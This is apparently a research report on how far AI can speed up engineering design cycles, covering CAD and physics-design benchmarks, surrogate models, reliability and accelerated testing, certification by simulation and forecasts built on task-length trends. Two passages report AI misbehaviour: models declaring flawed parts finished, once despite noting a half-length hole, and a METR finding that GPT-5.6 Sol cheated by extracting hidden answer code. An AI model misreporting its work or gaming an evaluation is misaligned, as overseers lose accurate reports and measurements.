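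Code that runs can still produce the wrong part. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write code for 13 simple parts, such as flanges, stepped shafts and L-shaped brackets, and measured the results. They counted an attempt as a silent failure if the model declared the part finished and the part looked valid but missed a requirement. Each row of the table covers 156 attempts.

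| What the model had to do | Correct parts | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code once, with no measurements | 64% | 14% |
| Use measurements, but free to finish without checking the last version | 64% | 9% |
| See measurements of the final version before finishing | 78% | 3% |

Measurements helped much more when the model had to look at them before finishing. With this requirement, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got all 39 attempts right, so strong models can already draw simple parts reliably.

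The silent failures were large mistakes, such as a missing recess or a hole that stopped partway. Halving every tolerance did not change any verdict. In one case the model mentioned that a hole measured half its required length but still declared the part finished. Another 13 of the 31 silent failures, counted across the main setups, came from a single L-shaped bracket whose written requirements had two reasonable readings. A human expert who checked the grading read them differently from the grader. An experienced engineer might have asked the customer which reading was intended.

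Industrial parts are harder because much of the design comes from standards and habit. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 106 families of parts, including gears, springs and drills. When asked to change an existing design, the best model, GPT-5.3, closed an average of 86.5% of the gap between the old shape and the requested one. Models did much worse at rebuilding a part from pictures. The best general-purpose model scored 0.32 on a combined measure, while a small model trained on the benchmark's own parts reached 0.76. One model drew a spring with evenly spaced coils, although the relevant standard requires flattened ends so that the spring sits level.

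### Meeting a performance target

The newest models are much better at producing valid designs than designs that perform well. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026) gave agents 26 tasks in designing devices that filter, split or steer light, with simulators to test their ideas. GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks but met the performance targets in only two. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed five of the 26 tasks (19%), the highest score of any agent.

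Results on optical devices are only a rough guide to results on mechanical ones, and a company could allow more time than the benchmark does. When a weaker model got four hours per task instead of two, and more simulator runs, its valid designs rose from three to six out of 16.

Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, compared language models with an experienced student-competition rocketeer on model rocket design. The models chose each rocket's motor, dimensions and parachutes, and a flight simulator scored the designs. The models' first designs for reaching a target altitude were better than the person's, but the person then improved faster. The person's best score was 76.6, while Claude 3.7 levelled off at 75.7 after 30 attempts. On a harder task, landing near a target, the person reached 91.6 and the best model 71.8.

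Simonds then trained a small model by trial and error in the simulator, and it beat the person. The comparison involves one person and models from early 2025, but it suggests that AI can become very good at a design task when a fast simulator can score it. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) found a different weakness in a competition to plan an asteroid-mining campaign, where advanced models framed the problem well but made mistakes with units and boundary conditions when they implemented their plans.

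### Shaping a part under load

Much of what companies sell as generative design relies on topology optimisation, a method that engineers have used since the 1990s. The software fills the space where the part may go with small elements and gives each element e a density xₑ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then solves

$$\min_x\ F^{\mathsf T}u\quad\text{subject to}\quad K(x)\,u=F,\qquad \sum_e v_e x_e\le V$$

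F is the load, u is how far each point moves and K is the stiffness of the part. The product FᵀU measures how much the part deforms under the load, so the stiffest part has the smallest value. The last condition limits the total material to V, where vₑ is the volume of each element.

A common version of topology optimization makes an element's stiffness proportional to the cube of its density. A half-dense element then uses half the material but provides only an eighth of the stiffness, which pushes the software towards elements that are either solid or empty. In each round, the software simulates the part, calculates how much each element contributes to its stiffness, and moves material to where it adds the most. A typical run takes dozens to hundreds of rounds.

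An optimiser accounts only for the loads it is given, so a bracket optimised to hold a weight may snap when a technician leans on it sideways. A faster optimiser doesn't help an engineer think of the missing load. *The Intelligent Workflow* (Grosser, 2025), based on a year of interviews with engineers and researchers, describes the bottleneck moving to requirements once designs become easy to generate.

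### Simulating faster with surrogate models

Each round of optimisation needs a simulation, and a solver can take hours or days to compute the airflow around a car. A surrogate model approximates the solver's answer in seconds. To build one, engineers run the solver on many shapes, then train a neural network on the results to predict the pressures and forces from the shape and the conditions. They test it on shapes left out of the training data, use it to search for good designs, and check the best few with the solver.

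In *Transolver*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a model of this kind on simulations of 789 car shapes. For new cars from the same collection, its drag figures differed from the solver's by about 1% on average. When they applied the method to aircraft wing sections, the average error in lift was about 10% for conditions like those in training, about 15% at unfamiliar angles to the airflow and about 30% at unfamiliar flow conditions. Even then, the model ranked the wing sections in almost the right order. An engineer could use such a model to pick the most promising designs outside its training range, but would need the solver to find out how well they perform.

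These errors are measured against the solver, which has its own errors. Crashes are harder to approximate than airflow because a small change can make a beam fold in a different place.

Whether a surrogate saves computing depends on how many designs the team wants to compare:

> designs needed to break even = training runs + checking runs + (time to train the model ÷ time per solver run)

If each solver run takes a day, then 789 runs for training data, ten runs for checks and a day of training take 800 days in total, so the trained model saves time only if the team evaluates more than 800 designs. Few projects compare that many unless an optimiser does the searching.

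The surrogate can save calendar time much sooner. Suppose a team expects 20 redesigns, each depending on the last result. With the solver alone, that takes 20 days. If the team can run 100 simulations at once, generating the training data takes eight days, and training and the final checks take a day each. The team finishes in ten days but uses about 40 times as much computing. For the next similar car, the team needs only the search and the checks, which take about a day.

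Anand (2025), in *AI and the Promise of Hardware Iteration at Software Speed*, argues from conversations with potential customers that adoption is slow because engineers can't easily judge these tools, and that engineers are most reluctant where a failure could hurt people. Anand works for an investor in hardware companies but calls hardware development at the speed of software "a long way away".

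### Rockets and a circuit board that people built

Pak and colleagues' agent designed four model rockets, which its developers printed and assembled, then flew on 3 May 2026. The largest body took four days to print, and one rocket was the 38th version the agent had produced. All four flew stably. The two rockets with altimeters reached 81% and 84% of the altitude the simulator had predicted.

Only two rockets came back fit to fly again. In a third, the small explosive charge that releases the parachute split the body. In the fourth, the parachute section failed to separate, and the rocket buried itself about four metres deep. Both failures happened at a joint or fastening when the charge fired. The simulations mainly covered stability and the flight path. Ground tests of the charges might have caught both failures.

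LEAP 71, a Dubai company, has taken computer-generated engines furthest. Its program, Noyron, encodes physics, engineering rules and manufacturing limits, and generates a complete engine from a specification. It is closer to a very large set of engineering rules than to a language model. In 2024 the company fired its first engine, a 5-kilonewton thruster, at Airborne Engineering's site in England (*LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*, 2024). According to *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*, the engine worked on the first attempt, and the company went from final specification to manufacture in less than two weeks.

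The physical steps involved several companies. According to TCT Magazine, a firm in Munich printed the engine in copper alloy and the University of Sheffield finished it. Hours before the firing, some of the team still worried that metal powder was blocking the thin cooling channels.

3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that two of LEAP 71's later, larger engines went from specification to firing in under three weeks. The conventional one ran steadily and burned its fuel with over 93% efficiency. The other was an aerospike, which directs its exhaust along a central spike and is much harder to cool. Start-up problems limited it to one burn. Over 18 months, the company fired about one engine a month and used the results to improve Noyron.

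Reaching a first firing in three weeks is a large speed-up for that part of the cycle. Huracan took about four years to reach its system-level firings, but that engine has its own electric pumps and had to restart and change thrust, so the comparison overstates LEAP 71's advantage. Printing the company's next engine, which has 200 kilonewtons of thrust, took 289 hours without a break, according to 3D ADEPT Media (2026). Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use it in a spacecraft, announced the finished engine in March, with firings due later in the year. TCT Magazine puts the first launch in 2030, so the twelve days of printing are a tiny part of the schedule.

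Circuit boards have a similar split between fast layout and slower work around it. In 2025 the start-up Quilter used its AI to lay out a small computer with 843 components, and the finished boards started up on the first attempt. The company says people spent 38.5 hours on the project, compared with the 428 hours that professional designers had quoted. This elevenfold saving is relative to a quote, not a measured project. People supplied the circuit diagram and cleaned up the layout, and a factory still had to make and assemble the boards.

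### Earlier design software and aircraft

Grosser expects AI to shorten engineering cycles from months to minutes. CAD raised similar hopes, but Grosser describes the productivity gains from the digital era as "incremental rather than transformative". Two Boeing airliners allow a comparison of development times before and after CAD. The 747 came before CAD, and the 777 was the first airliner Boeing designed entirely in 3D on computers.

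| Airliner | Launch | First airline service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 747 | April 1966 | January 1970 | 45 |
| 777 | October 1990 | June 1995 | 56 |
| 787 | April 2004 | October 2011 | 90 |

The 777 took longer than the 747 even though, by Boeing's account, digital design cut changes and rework by more than half. The 787 had the best software of the three and took twice as long as the 747. Many of its delays came from new materials and from suppliers who delivered unfinished sections, problems that better CAD wouldn't have fixed. Boeing had planned to finish the 787 in about 49 months, which was no faster than the 747.

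Newer airliners are also harder to design. Grosser cites an estimate that the amount of software in aircraft doubled roughly every four years over several decades. The 777 and 787 might have taken much longer without CAD. As in chip design, engineers seem to have used most of the gain to make a more complex product. A forecaster who measured the speed-up in drawing or stress analysis in 1995 would have wrongly predicted much shorter projects.

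### Car programmes and reorganised work

Carmakers have shortened their development cycles, but much of the difference in speed between companies comes from how they organise the work. Womack, Jones and Roos, in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), found that Japanese carmakers in the 1980s developed a new car in about 46 months and American ones in about 60. Japanese project leaders had more authority, their teams were smaller, and they started making the tools for body panels before the design was complete.

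The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in 2024 that Chinese electric-car makers needed about 20 months to develop a new car, compared with about 40 for established carmakers. Both groups can buy much the same design software, but Chinese companies overlap more stages of development, reuse batteries and platforms, work long hours with suppliers nearby, and finish some software after the car goes on sale. Some also do less physical testing, so the difference may be smaller for cars of equal quality.

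Established carmakers now take 40 months to develop a car, about 1.5 times faster than the American average in the 1980s. That gain took more than 30 years and includes the effects of CAD, crash simulation and lessons from Japan. A company that adopts AI will often reorganise its teams too, and may credit the software with the whole improvement. The fairest test would compare that company with a competitor that reorganised without AI.

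### A stage-by-stage estimate

The table divides a 40-month car programme into stages. The total matches AlixPartners' figure for established carmakers, but the months per stage are assumptions about how much time each stage adds to the project. The speed-ups are judgements about future agents, which would do the geometry and simulation ten times faster and predict results well enough to halve the time spent on prototypes.

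| Stage | Months | Present AI, low | Present AI, high | Future agents | Main limit at present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and concept | 6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1 | Deciding what customers want |
| Geometry | 8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 10 | Parts that must fit together |
| Simulation | 4 | 1.2 | 3 | 10 | Errors on unfamiliar designs |
| Prototypes and tests | 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2 | Building and driving real cars |
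| Tools and factory preparation | 8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1 | Cutting and adjusting steel dies |
| Certification | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | Required tests and approvals |
| **Whole programme, months** | **40** | **38.6** | **30.6** | **24.2** | |
| **Whole programme, speed-up** | | **1.0** | **1.3** | **1.7** | |

For a single part that needs no certification, the range of speedups is much wider, from about 1.1 to 10 times. The speedup is near the low end if a workshop takes three weeks to make the part whatever the designer does. The high end is McClelland's estimate for NASA brackets, where the software also removed most of the hand-offs between specialists.

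Even with the future agents, an established carmaker would be slower than Chinese companies are now. If it first reorganised to reach 20 months, with every stage taking half as long, the same agents would cut the programme to about 12 months. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because companies that already overlap their stages have less waiting left to remove. For example, a team that starts cutting dies while still drawing the car gains little from finishing the drawings early.

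## How far building and testing can be shortened

The physical floor of a design cycle is the time it would take if all thinking and computing were instant. In the 40-month car programme, requirements, geometry and simulation would drop to zero, leaving 22 months for prototypes, factory tools and certification. Chinese electric-car makers complete entire programmes in about 20 months, so 22 months is probably not a hard minimum. Stage times from past projects include queues and repeated work, and a company can cut some of both.

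Engineers can reduce the minimum time that building and testing take by testing more units at once, stressing them harder, replacing tests with simulation, or having robots do the work. Each method has a limit that a forecaster can estimate.

### Testing many units at once

A company often has to show that a certain share of its products, R, will survive a certain amount of use. If each unit survives with probability R, all n units in a test survive with probability Rⁿ. Engineers who want confidence C choose n so that a product with a reliability of only R would pass by luck with probability 1 − C at most. Solving Rⁿ = 1 − C gives

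$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

A test must run 230 units without a failure to show 99% reliability at 90% confidence, since ln(0.1)/ln(0.99) is 229.1. The *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), from the US standards organisation ASTM, gives the same number, and 388 units if the plan allows one failure. Showing 99.9% reliability at the same confidence, with no failures, takes 2,302 units.

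Testing 230 units takes 23 rounds with ten test rigs and one round with 230. More rigs can't shorten that one round. A product must also be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If 0.5% of units fail, which is half the permitted rate, all 230 survive only 32% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, no more than about one unit in 2,200 can fail. A failed test usually means another pass through the cycle, so AI that improves a design could shorten testing too.

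When failures come at random, from voltage spikes for example, engineers can also test more units for less time each. To show an average life of 50,000 hours at 90% confidence, they need a total of about 115,000 hours of testing across all units without a failure. Ten units reach that total in 16 months, and a thousand units reach it in five days.

Extra units are a poor substitute for time when products wear out, because a short test ends before the wear begins. For a required life L and a test of length t, ASTM gives

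$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}\left(\frac{L}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where β measures how steeply the risk of failure rises with age. It is 1 for random failures, 1.5 to 2 for a common kind of bearing damage, and 4.5 to 6 for fatigue in aerospace parts. The table shows how many units must survive to demonstrate 99% reliability at 90% confidence.

| Cause of failure | β | Test lasts the full required life | Half of it | A tenth of it |
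|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random events | 1 | 230 | 459 | 2,292 |
| Bearing damage | 2 | 230 | 917 | 22,911 |
| Metal fatigue | 5 | 230 | 7,332 | about 23 million |

For metal fatigue, running a longer test is far cheaper than building more units. If each unit is tested for twice the required life, eight units are enough. The formula also assumes that engineers know β and that the wear has one cause. If a new alloy starts to corrode only after five years, a one-year test will miss the problem no matter how many samples it includes.

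### Stressing the units harder

Some tests have to be much shorter than the life of the product. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years.

The simplest way to shorten a life test is to use the product more often. A bearing in a washing machine that does eight loads a week has a median life of 12 years. At 112 loads a week, it would reach that point in about ten months. This works only if the faster pace doesn't change how the part fails. A toaster, for instance, has to cool down between uses, or the test will measure overheating instead of normal wear.

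Heat speeds up many of the chemical reactions that age a product. The ageing factor is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents, and engineers usually calculate it with the Arrhenius formula:

$$\text{ageing factor}=\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

The temperatures are in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Eₐ, the activation energy, measures how strongly the reaction responds to heat. For example, a chip might normally run at 55 °C (328.15 K) and be tested at 125 °C (398.15 K), with an Eₐ of 0.7 eV. Then Eₐ/k is about 8,123 and the difference in the brackets is 0.000536. Their product is 4.35, and the ageing factor is e to that power, about 78. The chipmaker Analog Devices lists 77 for the same conditions in *Details of Reliability Calculations*. At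 this rate, a test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, represents nearly nine years of use.

The result depends heavily on Eₐ. If the true value is 0.6 eV, the factor is only 42 and the six weeks represent less than five years. Evans, a reliability specialist whom Escobar and Meeker quote, thought factors of 10 were reasonable but much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". Chipmakers have decades of experience with the same kinds of failure, which helps justify a higher factor. A company with a new battery material has no such record, so a forecaster should rarely assume a factor above 10 in that case.

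Heat can also cause a failure that would never happen in normal use. In one test of light-emitting diodes that Escobar and Meeker describe, the units tested at the highest temperature and current developed a new kind of failure. Including those units in the calculations gave physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, so engineers had to discard the data.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the chip has a second weakness with an activation energy of 0.3 eV. Heat speeds up this kind of ageing only 6.5 times, so the same six weeks of testing represent nine years of the first kind but only about nine months of the second. The chip could pass the test and still fail in its second year. Tests that repeatedly heat and cool the product have the same problem. Doubling the temperature swing makes some metals fail about four times sooner and the plastic around a chip about 32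 times sooner, so no single test ages the whole product evenly.

Engineers can combine heat with larger samples by multiplying t in the wear formula by the ageing factor. With a factor of 10, a test lasting a tenth of the required life needs only 230 units. But if the true factor is 5, the test has covered only half the life, and a product that fails through bearing damage would have needed 917 units.

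### Replacing tests with simulation

As of 2026, regulators and safety assessors accept simulation as evidence, mostly alongside physical tests that show the simulation is accurate. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, began counting simulated frontal crashes in January. Its *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) requires a carmaker to simulate a set of crashes and submit the results at least two weeks before two physical sled tests. A sled reproduces the deceleration of a crash with real seats, belts, airbags and dummies, without wrecking a car. If the simulation doesn't match the sled tests, the carmaker may correct only details of the test set-up, such as the dummy's starting position.

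The simulation only has to match the sled test fairly loosely. If an injury measure reaches 60% of its permitted limit on the sled, any simulated figure between 30% and 90% passes. The simulated signals must also resemble the sensor readings. Once the model passes, its results for crashes that nobody tested physically count towards the rating.

Euro NCAP's scheme doesn't yet save much time. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues report in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that Euro NCAP used sleds and simulation to cover more body sizes and crash speeds because full-scale tests are expensive. Sleds and simulation together supply 20 of the 100 points for crash protection, while full-scale crashes still supply 55. The car must also get legal approval, which is separate from the rating, before the sled tests.

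Aviation regulators are moving in the same direction. *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026), from the European standards body EUROCAE, describes how simulator tests with pilots can partly or fully replace flight tests of handling for aircraft that take off vertically, such as air taxis. For the structure of large aircraft, the European aviation regulator EASA wants to focus first on new parts that resemble old ones, with models that earlier tests have confirmed.

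Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026) reports a trial in which simulations of the Airbus A320's wing flaps agreed with existing test results. Markus Fischer of DLR, the German aerospace research centre, said that engineers "have to test more to gain trust" at the beginning. The first aircraft to use a new kind of simulation may therefore take at least as long to certify as before, and the saving will probably start with the second product in a family.

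Medicine has gone further in replacing animal tests with simulation than in replacing trials in people. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reports that almost half of the alternative methods companies submitted to the agency over 15 years were computational. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of people with diabetes in place of animal trials of an artificial pancreas, according to StarFish Medical's *Regulatory Clearance through Computational Simulation*. The FDA promotes trials of medical devices on virtual patients, but says that poor evidence of the models' credibility hampers their use.

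Animal tests can be misleading. In 2006 six volunteers became critically ill within minutes of taking an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at up to 500 times the dose. Laboratories can now test for that reaction with human blood and immune cells, which shows that a faster test can also be better.

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers physics-based models but not models that rely purely on AI. A device maker could search thousands of designs with an AI surrogate model, but would need a physics solver or a physical test to produce evidence under that guidance.

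### Robots and outside laboratories

Robots save little time when a machine or a chemical reaction sets the pace. In the Berkeley electrolyte laboratory, doubling the robots' speed would save 38 minutes on a process that takes about 22 hours, or less than 3%.

Working at night and at weekends saves more time. A technician who reloads a furnace every weekday afternoon completes five 21-hour rounds a week, while a robot can complete eight, which is 1.6 times as many. For short tasks that need constant attention, the extra hours can speed up work by a factor of at most 4.2, because a week has 168 hours and a technician works about 40 of them.

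To achieve this, a robot has to run for days without help. If a weekend's work has 500 steps and any failed step stops the line, a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps has less than a 1% chance of finishing alone. At 99.9% the chance is 61%, and at 99.99% it is 95%. A demonstration video of a few dozen successful steps is weak evidence of such reliability. By the formula for reliability tests, a maker who claims 99.9% should be able to show 2,302 steps in a row without a failure.

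It can be easier to change the process than to build a robot that copies a person. Squires describes how chemists at the National Laboratory of the Rockies replaced glassware and a stopwatch with pumps that mix chemicals in a continuous flow past sensors, so the robot arm only has to dispense the finished product. Automation also repeats each step exactly, which is useful for semiconductor films because laboratories often struggle to reproduce one another's recipes.

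Adding equipment takes time as well as money. If a testing campaign would take B months, and new equipment that makes it k times faster is ready after a months, then

> new length of the campaign = a + (B − a) ÷ k

If six months of a 12-month campaign are spent waiting, doubling capacity cuts the total to nine months, and ten times the capacity cuts it to 6.6. A new chip fab takes three to five years to reach high output, so it can't help a chip that is already close to tape-out.

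Renting an outside laboratory, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for their protein designs, avoids that wait. But shipping and queues lengthen each round. If results take two weeks to arrive, a team can complete at most 26 rounds a year, however quickly its AI chooses the next experiment. The drug start-up Capable avoids this delay by keeping its own animals.

### Three kinds of delay

Duraisamy sorts the bottlenecks in science into five kinds: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments, infrastructure and regulation. Sorting delays by what would shorten them is more useful for estimating the physical minimum time for building and testing. Money can shorten some delays, better prediction can remove others, and the rest depend on physics, biology or law.

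| Delay | Kind | What could shorten it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers queuing in a fab | Money | Spare machines and priority lots | Processing time |
| A metal part waiting three weeks for a workshop | Money | A machine reserved for the project | About a day |
| A second fabrication run to fix a chip | Prediction | Finding the fault before tape-out | One run |
| Phase 2 trials of drugs that don't work | Prediction | Better choice of targets | Trials of drugs that do |
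| 1,000 charges of a battery cell | Physics | Faster charging, if it doesn't change how the cell ages | Over five months at four hours per cycle |
| A year of follow-up in a lung-disease trial | Biology | An earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome | Time for the drug to act |
| Six-month monkey studies of some antibodies | Law | A change in the FDA's guidance | Nothing, where the study is dropped |

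Legal delays differ from the others because a regulator can remove them with a decision. In draft guidance in December 2025, the FDA proposed reducing or dropping the monkey studies. The change would save a drug project six months only if no other work was happening at the same time. Companies that sell worldwide may also have to satisfy other countries' rules, and RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that experts see international agreement as one of the remaining challenges.

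The same sorting can be applied to the car programme, whose floor of 22 months consists of ten for prototypes and tests, eight for factory tools and four for certification. If better prediction halved the prototype stage, and paying for more toolmakers and extra shifts halved the tool stage, the floor would fall to 13 months and the greatest possible speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 3.1 times. A tenfold speed-up would leave four months for the entire programme, which is as long as certification alone takes.

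## Turning speed-ups into dates

A speed-up measures how much faster AI makes a design cycle at one point in time. To put a date on a milestone, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast AI is improving and how long companies will take to rely on it. Existing forecasts are a good place to start, because some of their dates have passed and those predictions can be checked.

### Existing forecasts and how they have fared

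The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered questions about AI in science. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a later wave on AI's general abilities. For drugs, PharmTech (2023) reported an industry survey, and users of the prediction platform Manifold bet play money on the question *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the dates predicted by a small group that forecasts AI progress full time.

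| Question | Forecast | Who and when | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the FDA approve the first drug that AI fully discovered and developed? | 20% of respondents said in under two years, 62% within five | PharmTech, September 2023 | None by October 2026 |
| Will the FDA approve an AI-designed drug by the end of 2025? | 14% | Manifold, July 2025 | No |
| What share of sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered ones? | 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030, 25% in 2040 | LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | Not yet due |
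| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | Yes, in September 2026 |
| What is the longest software task that AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | Forecasting Research, experts, April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| When would an AI company rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work? | Mid-2028 | AI Futures, early 2026 | The same forecaster had said late 2029 three months before |

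The forecasts about work on a computer were too cautious. Some of LEAP's experts thought AI at the time could not do the creative mathematics needed to solve a Millennium problem. About a year later, OpenAI published a solution to the one on fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The drug forecasts were too optimistic. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug by October 2026, so the one in five PharmTech respondents who expected an approval in under two years were wrong. Six questions are a small sample, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence on design cycles. Forecasters should be more willing to move a date earlier when computers can check the work, and later when the work needs a factory or patients.

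Long trials also make some drug approval dates easier to forecast. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that AI will make desk research flourish by 2030, but notes that current pipelines largely determine which drugs regulators can approve by then. At the industry's average pace, a drug that starts phase 2 in January 2027 would win approval in early 2035.

The date of the first approval could still shift by years depending on what counts as an AI-generated drug. A Manifold question, *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, excludes drugs for which AI only picked the target. Rentosertib would count because AI also generated the molecule, and Insilico plans for an FDA decision in September 2030. The decision on zasocitinib is due in March 2027, but people will argue about whether the physics software behind it was AI.

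Government targets are harder to use. The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. There is no standard measure of either, so it would be hard to show whether the mission had succeeded. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set a more precise target in 2018, when it began a programme to lay out a chip within 24 hours with no human help. The programme's open-source software, OpenROAD, can do this for many modest designs, but eight years later chip companies still employ layout engineers for leading-edge products.

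### Extending the trend in task length

METR's *time horizon* is the most common basis for dating AI milestones. METR times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI model attempt the same ones. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success p on a task that takes a person t hours:

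$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is measured in human working time, and the model may finish in minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR (2026) updated the set of tasks in January and put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, or about six and a half months. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly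 every 3.6 months.

Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

> months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

The difficulty is deciding which task length corresponds to designing a chip. The table starts from a task length of 40 hours in November 2026 and is based on the assumption that designing a leading-edge chip takes 300 engineers two years.

| What AI must be able to do alone | Human hours | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 196 days |
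|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer's work for a month | 170 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One engineer's work for a year | 2,000 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| The whole project | 1.2 million | Spring 2031 | Late 2034 |

The date ranges from 2027 to 2034, mostly depending on how long a task AI must be able to complete, which the trend doesn't determine. People divide a chip into pieces that one engineer can handle, so AI probably doesn't need a horizon of 1.2 million hours. But it does need to make the pieces fit together, and a month-long task may not test that.

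A 50% success rate is also too low for a long project. If a chip needed ten such tasks in a row and nobody caught the failures, AI would finish about one project in a thousand. LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Extending the trend from May's 3.1 hours gives a date between October 2026 and early 2027. Either the panel expects the trend to slow soon, or it has underestimated AI again.

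The measurements become unreliable as models improve. In June METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. At the present pace, that gap equals more than a year of progress.

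Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Models therefore moved through that range quickly, and a doubling time that includes it may be too short. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the recent figures are less affected.

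The largest gap is between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. AI companies can train a model by trial and error on code or mathematics because a program can mark the answer, but they have no such program for marking a choice of research direction. For chips, the time-horizon trend is therefore a better guide to verification and layout than to architecture.

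### Uneven automation inside one company

OpenAI's staff use the company's best models, so its records show how automation spreads when access and cost are hardly a problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

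If the odds of success on the longer tasks kept rising at that pace, agents would complete 90% of them by early 2028. But success rates varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Writing serving code is more like chip engineering than monitoring is, because the code has to run correctly and fast on particular hardware.

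A project that needed one task of each kind would finish unaided only about 20% of the time, even though the average success rate is 52%. A forecaster who uses the average will therefore expect full automation too early. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI, so the rates are weak evidence of how well AI would do the tasks they keep.

Hong found a similar spread in Epoch AI's work. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but in research tasks the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

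### Comparing agents with earlier engineering tools

Forecasters can also estimate dates from how long engineers took to adopt earlier tools. Logic synthesis, which turns a designer's code into logic gates, went on sale in the late 1980s and became normal practice in about ten years. Aircraft makers took about as long to get from the first commercial 3D CAD programs to the Boeing 777, which was designed in 3D CAD. High-level synthesis, which turns an ordinary program into logic code, has been on sale since the mid-1990s, but chip companies still use it only for some blocks.

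Design software vendors began selling chip agents around 2025 and 2026. If agents spread as quickly as logic synthesis did, they will be normal practice by about 2036. They could spread faster, because an agent operates the software that engineers already own, and large companies are already trying them. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that OpenAI's models improved the combined power, performance and area of AMD's next flagship graphics chip and allegedly compressed a year of development into less than five months. That would be a speed-up of at least 2.4. Discounting this figure because it comes from a seller gives a speed-up of between 1.0 and 1.3. The project is still good evidence that a leading chipmaker will let AI work on its most important product.

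The comparison fails partly because its result depends heavily on which tool the forecaster picks, and most people remember the successes. It also measures how many companies use a tool, not how much work the tool leaves for people. For example, logic synthesis almost completely took over drawing gates, but chip companies then designed bigger chips and hired more engineers.

### A ladder of milestones

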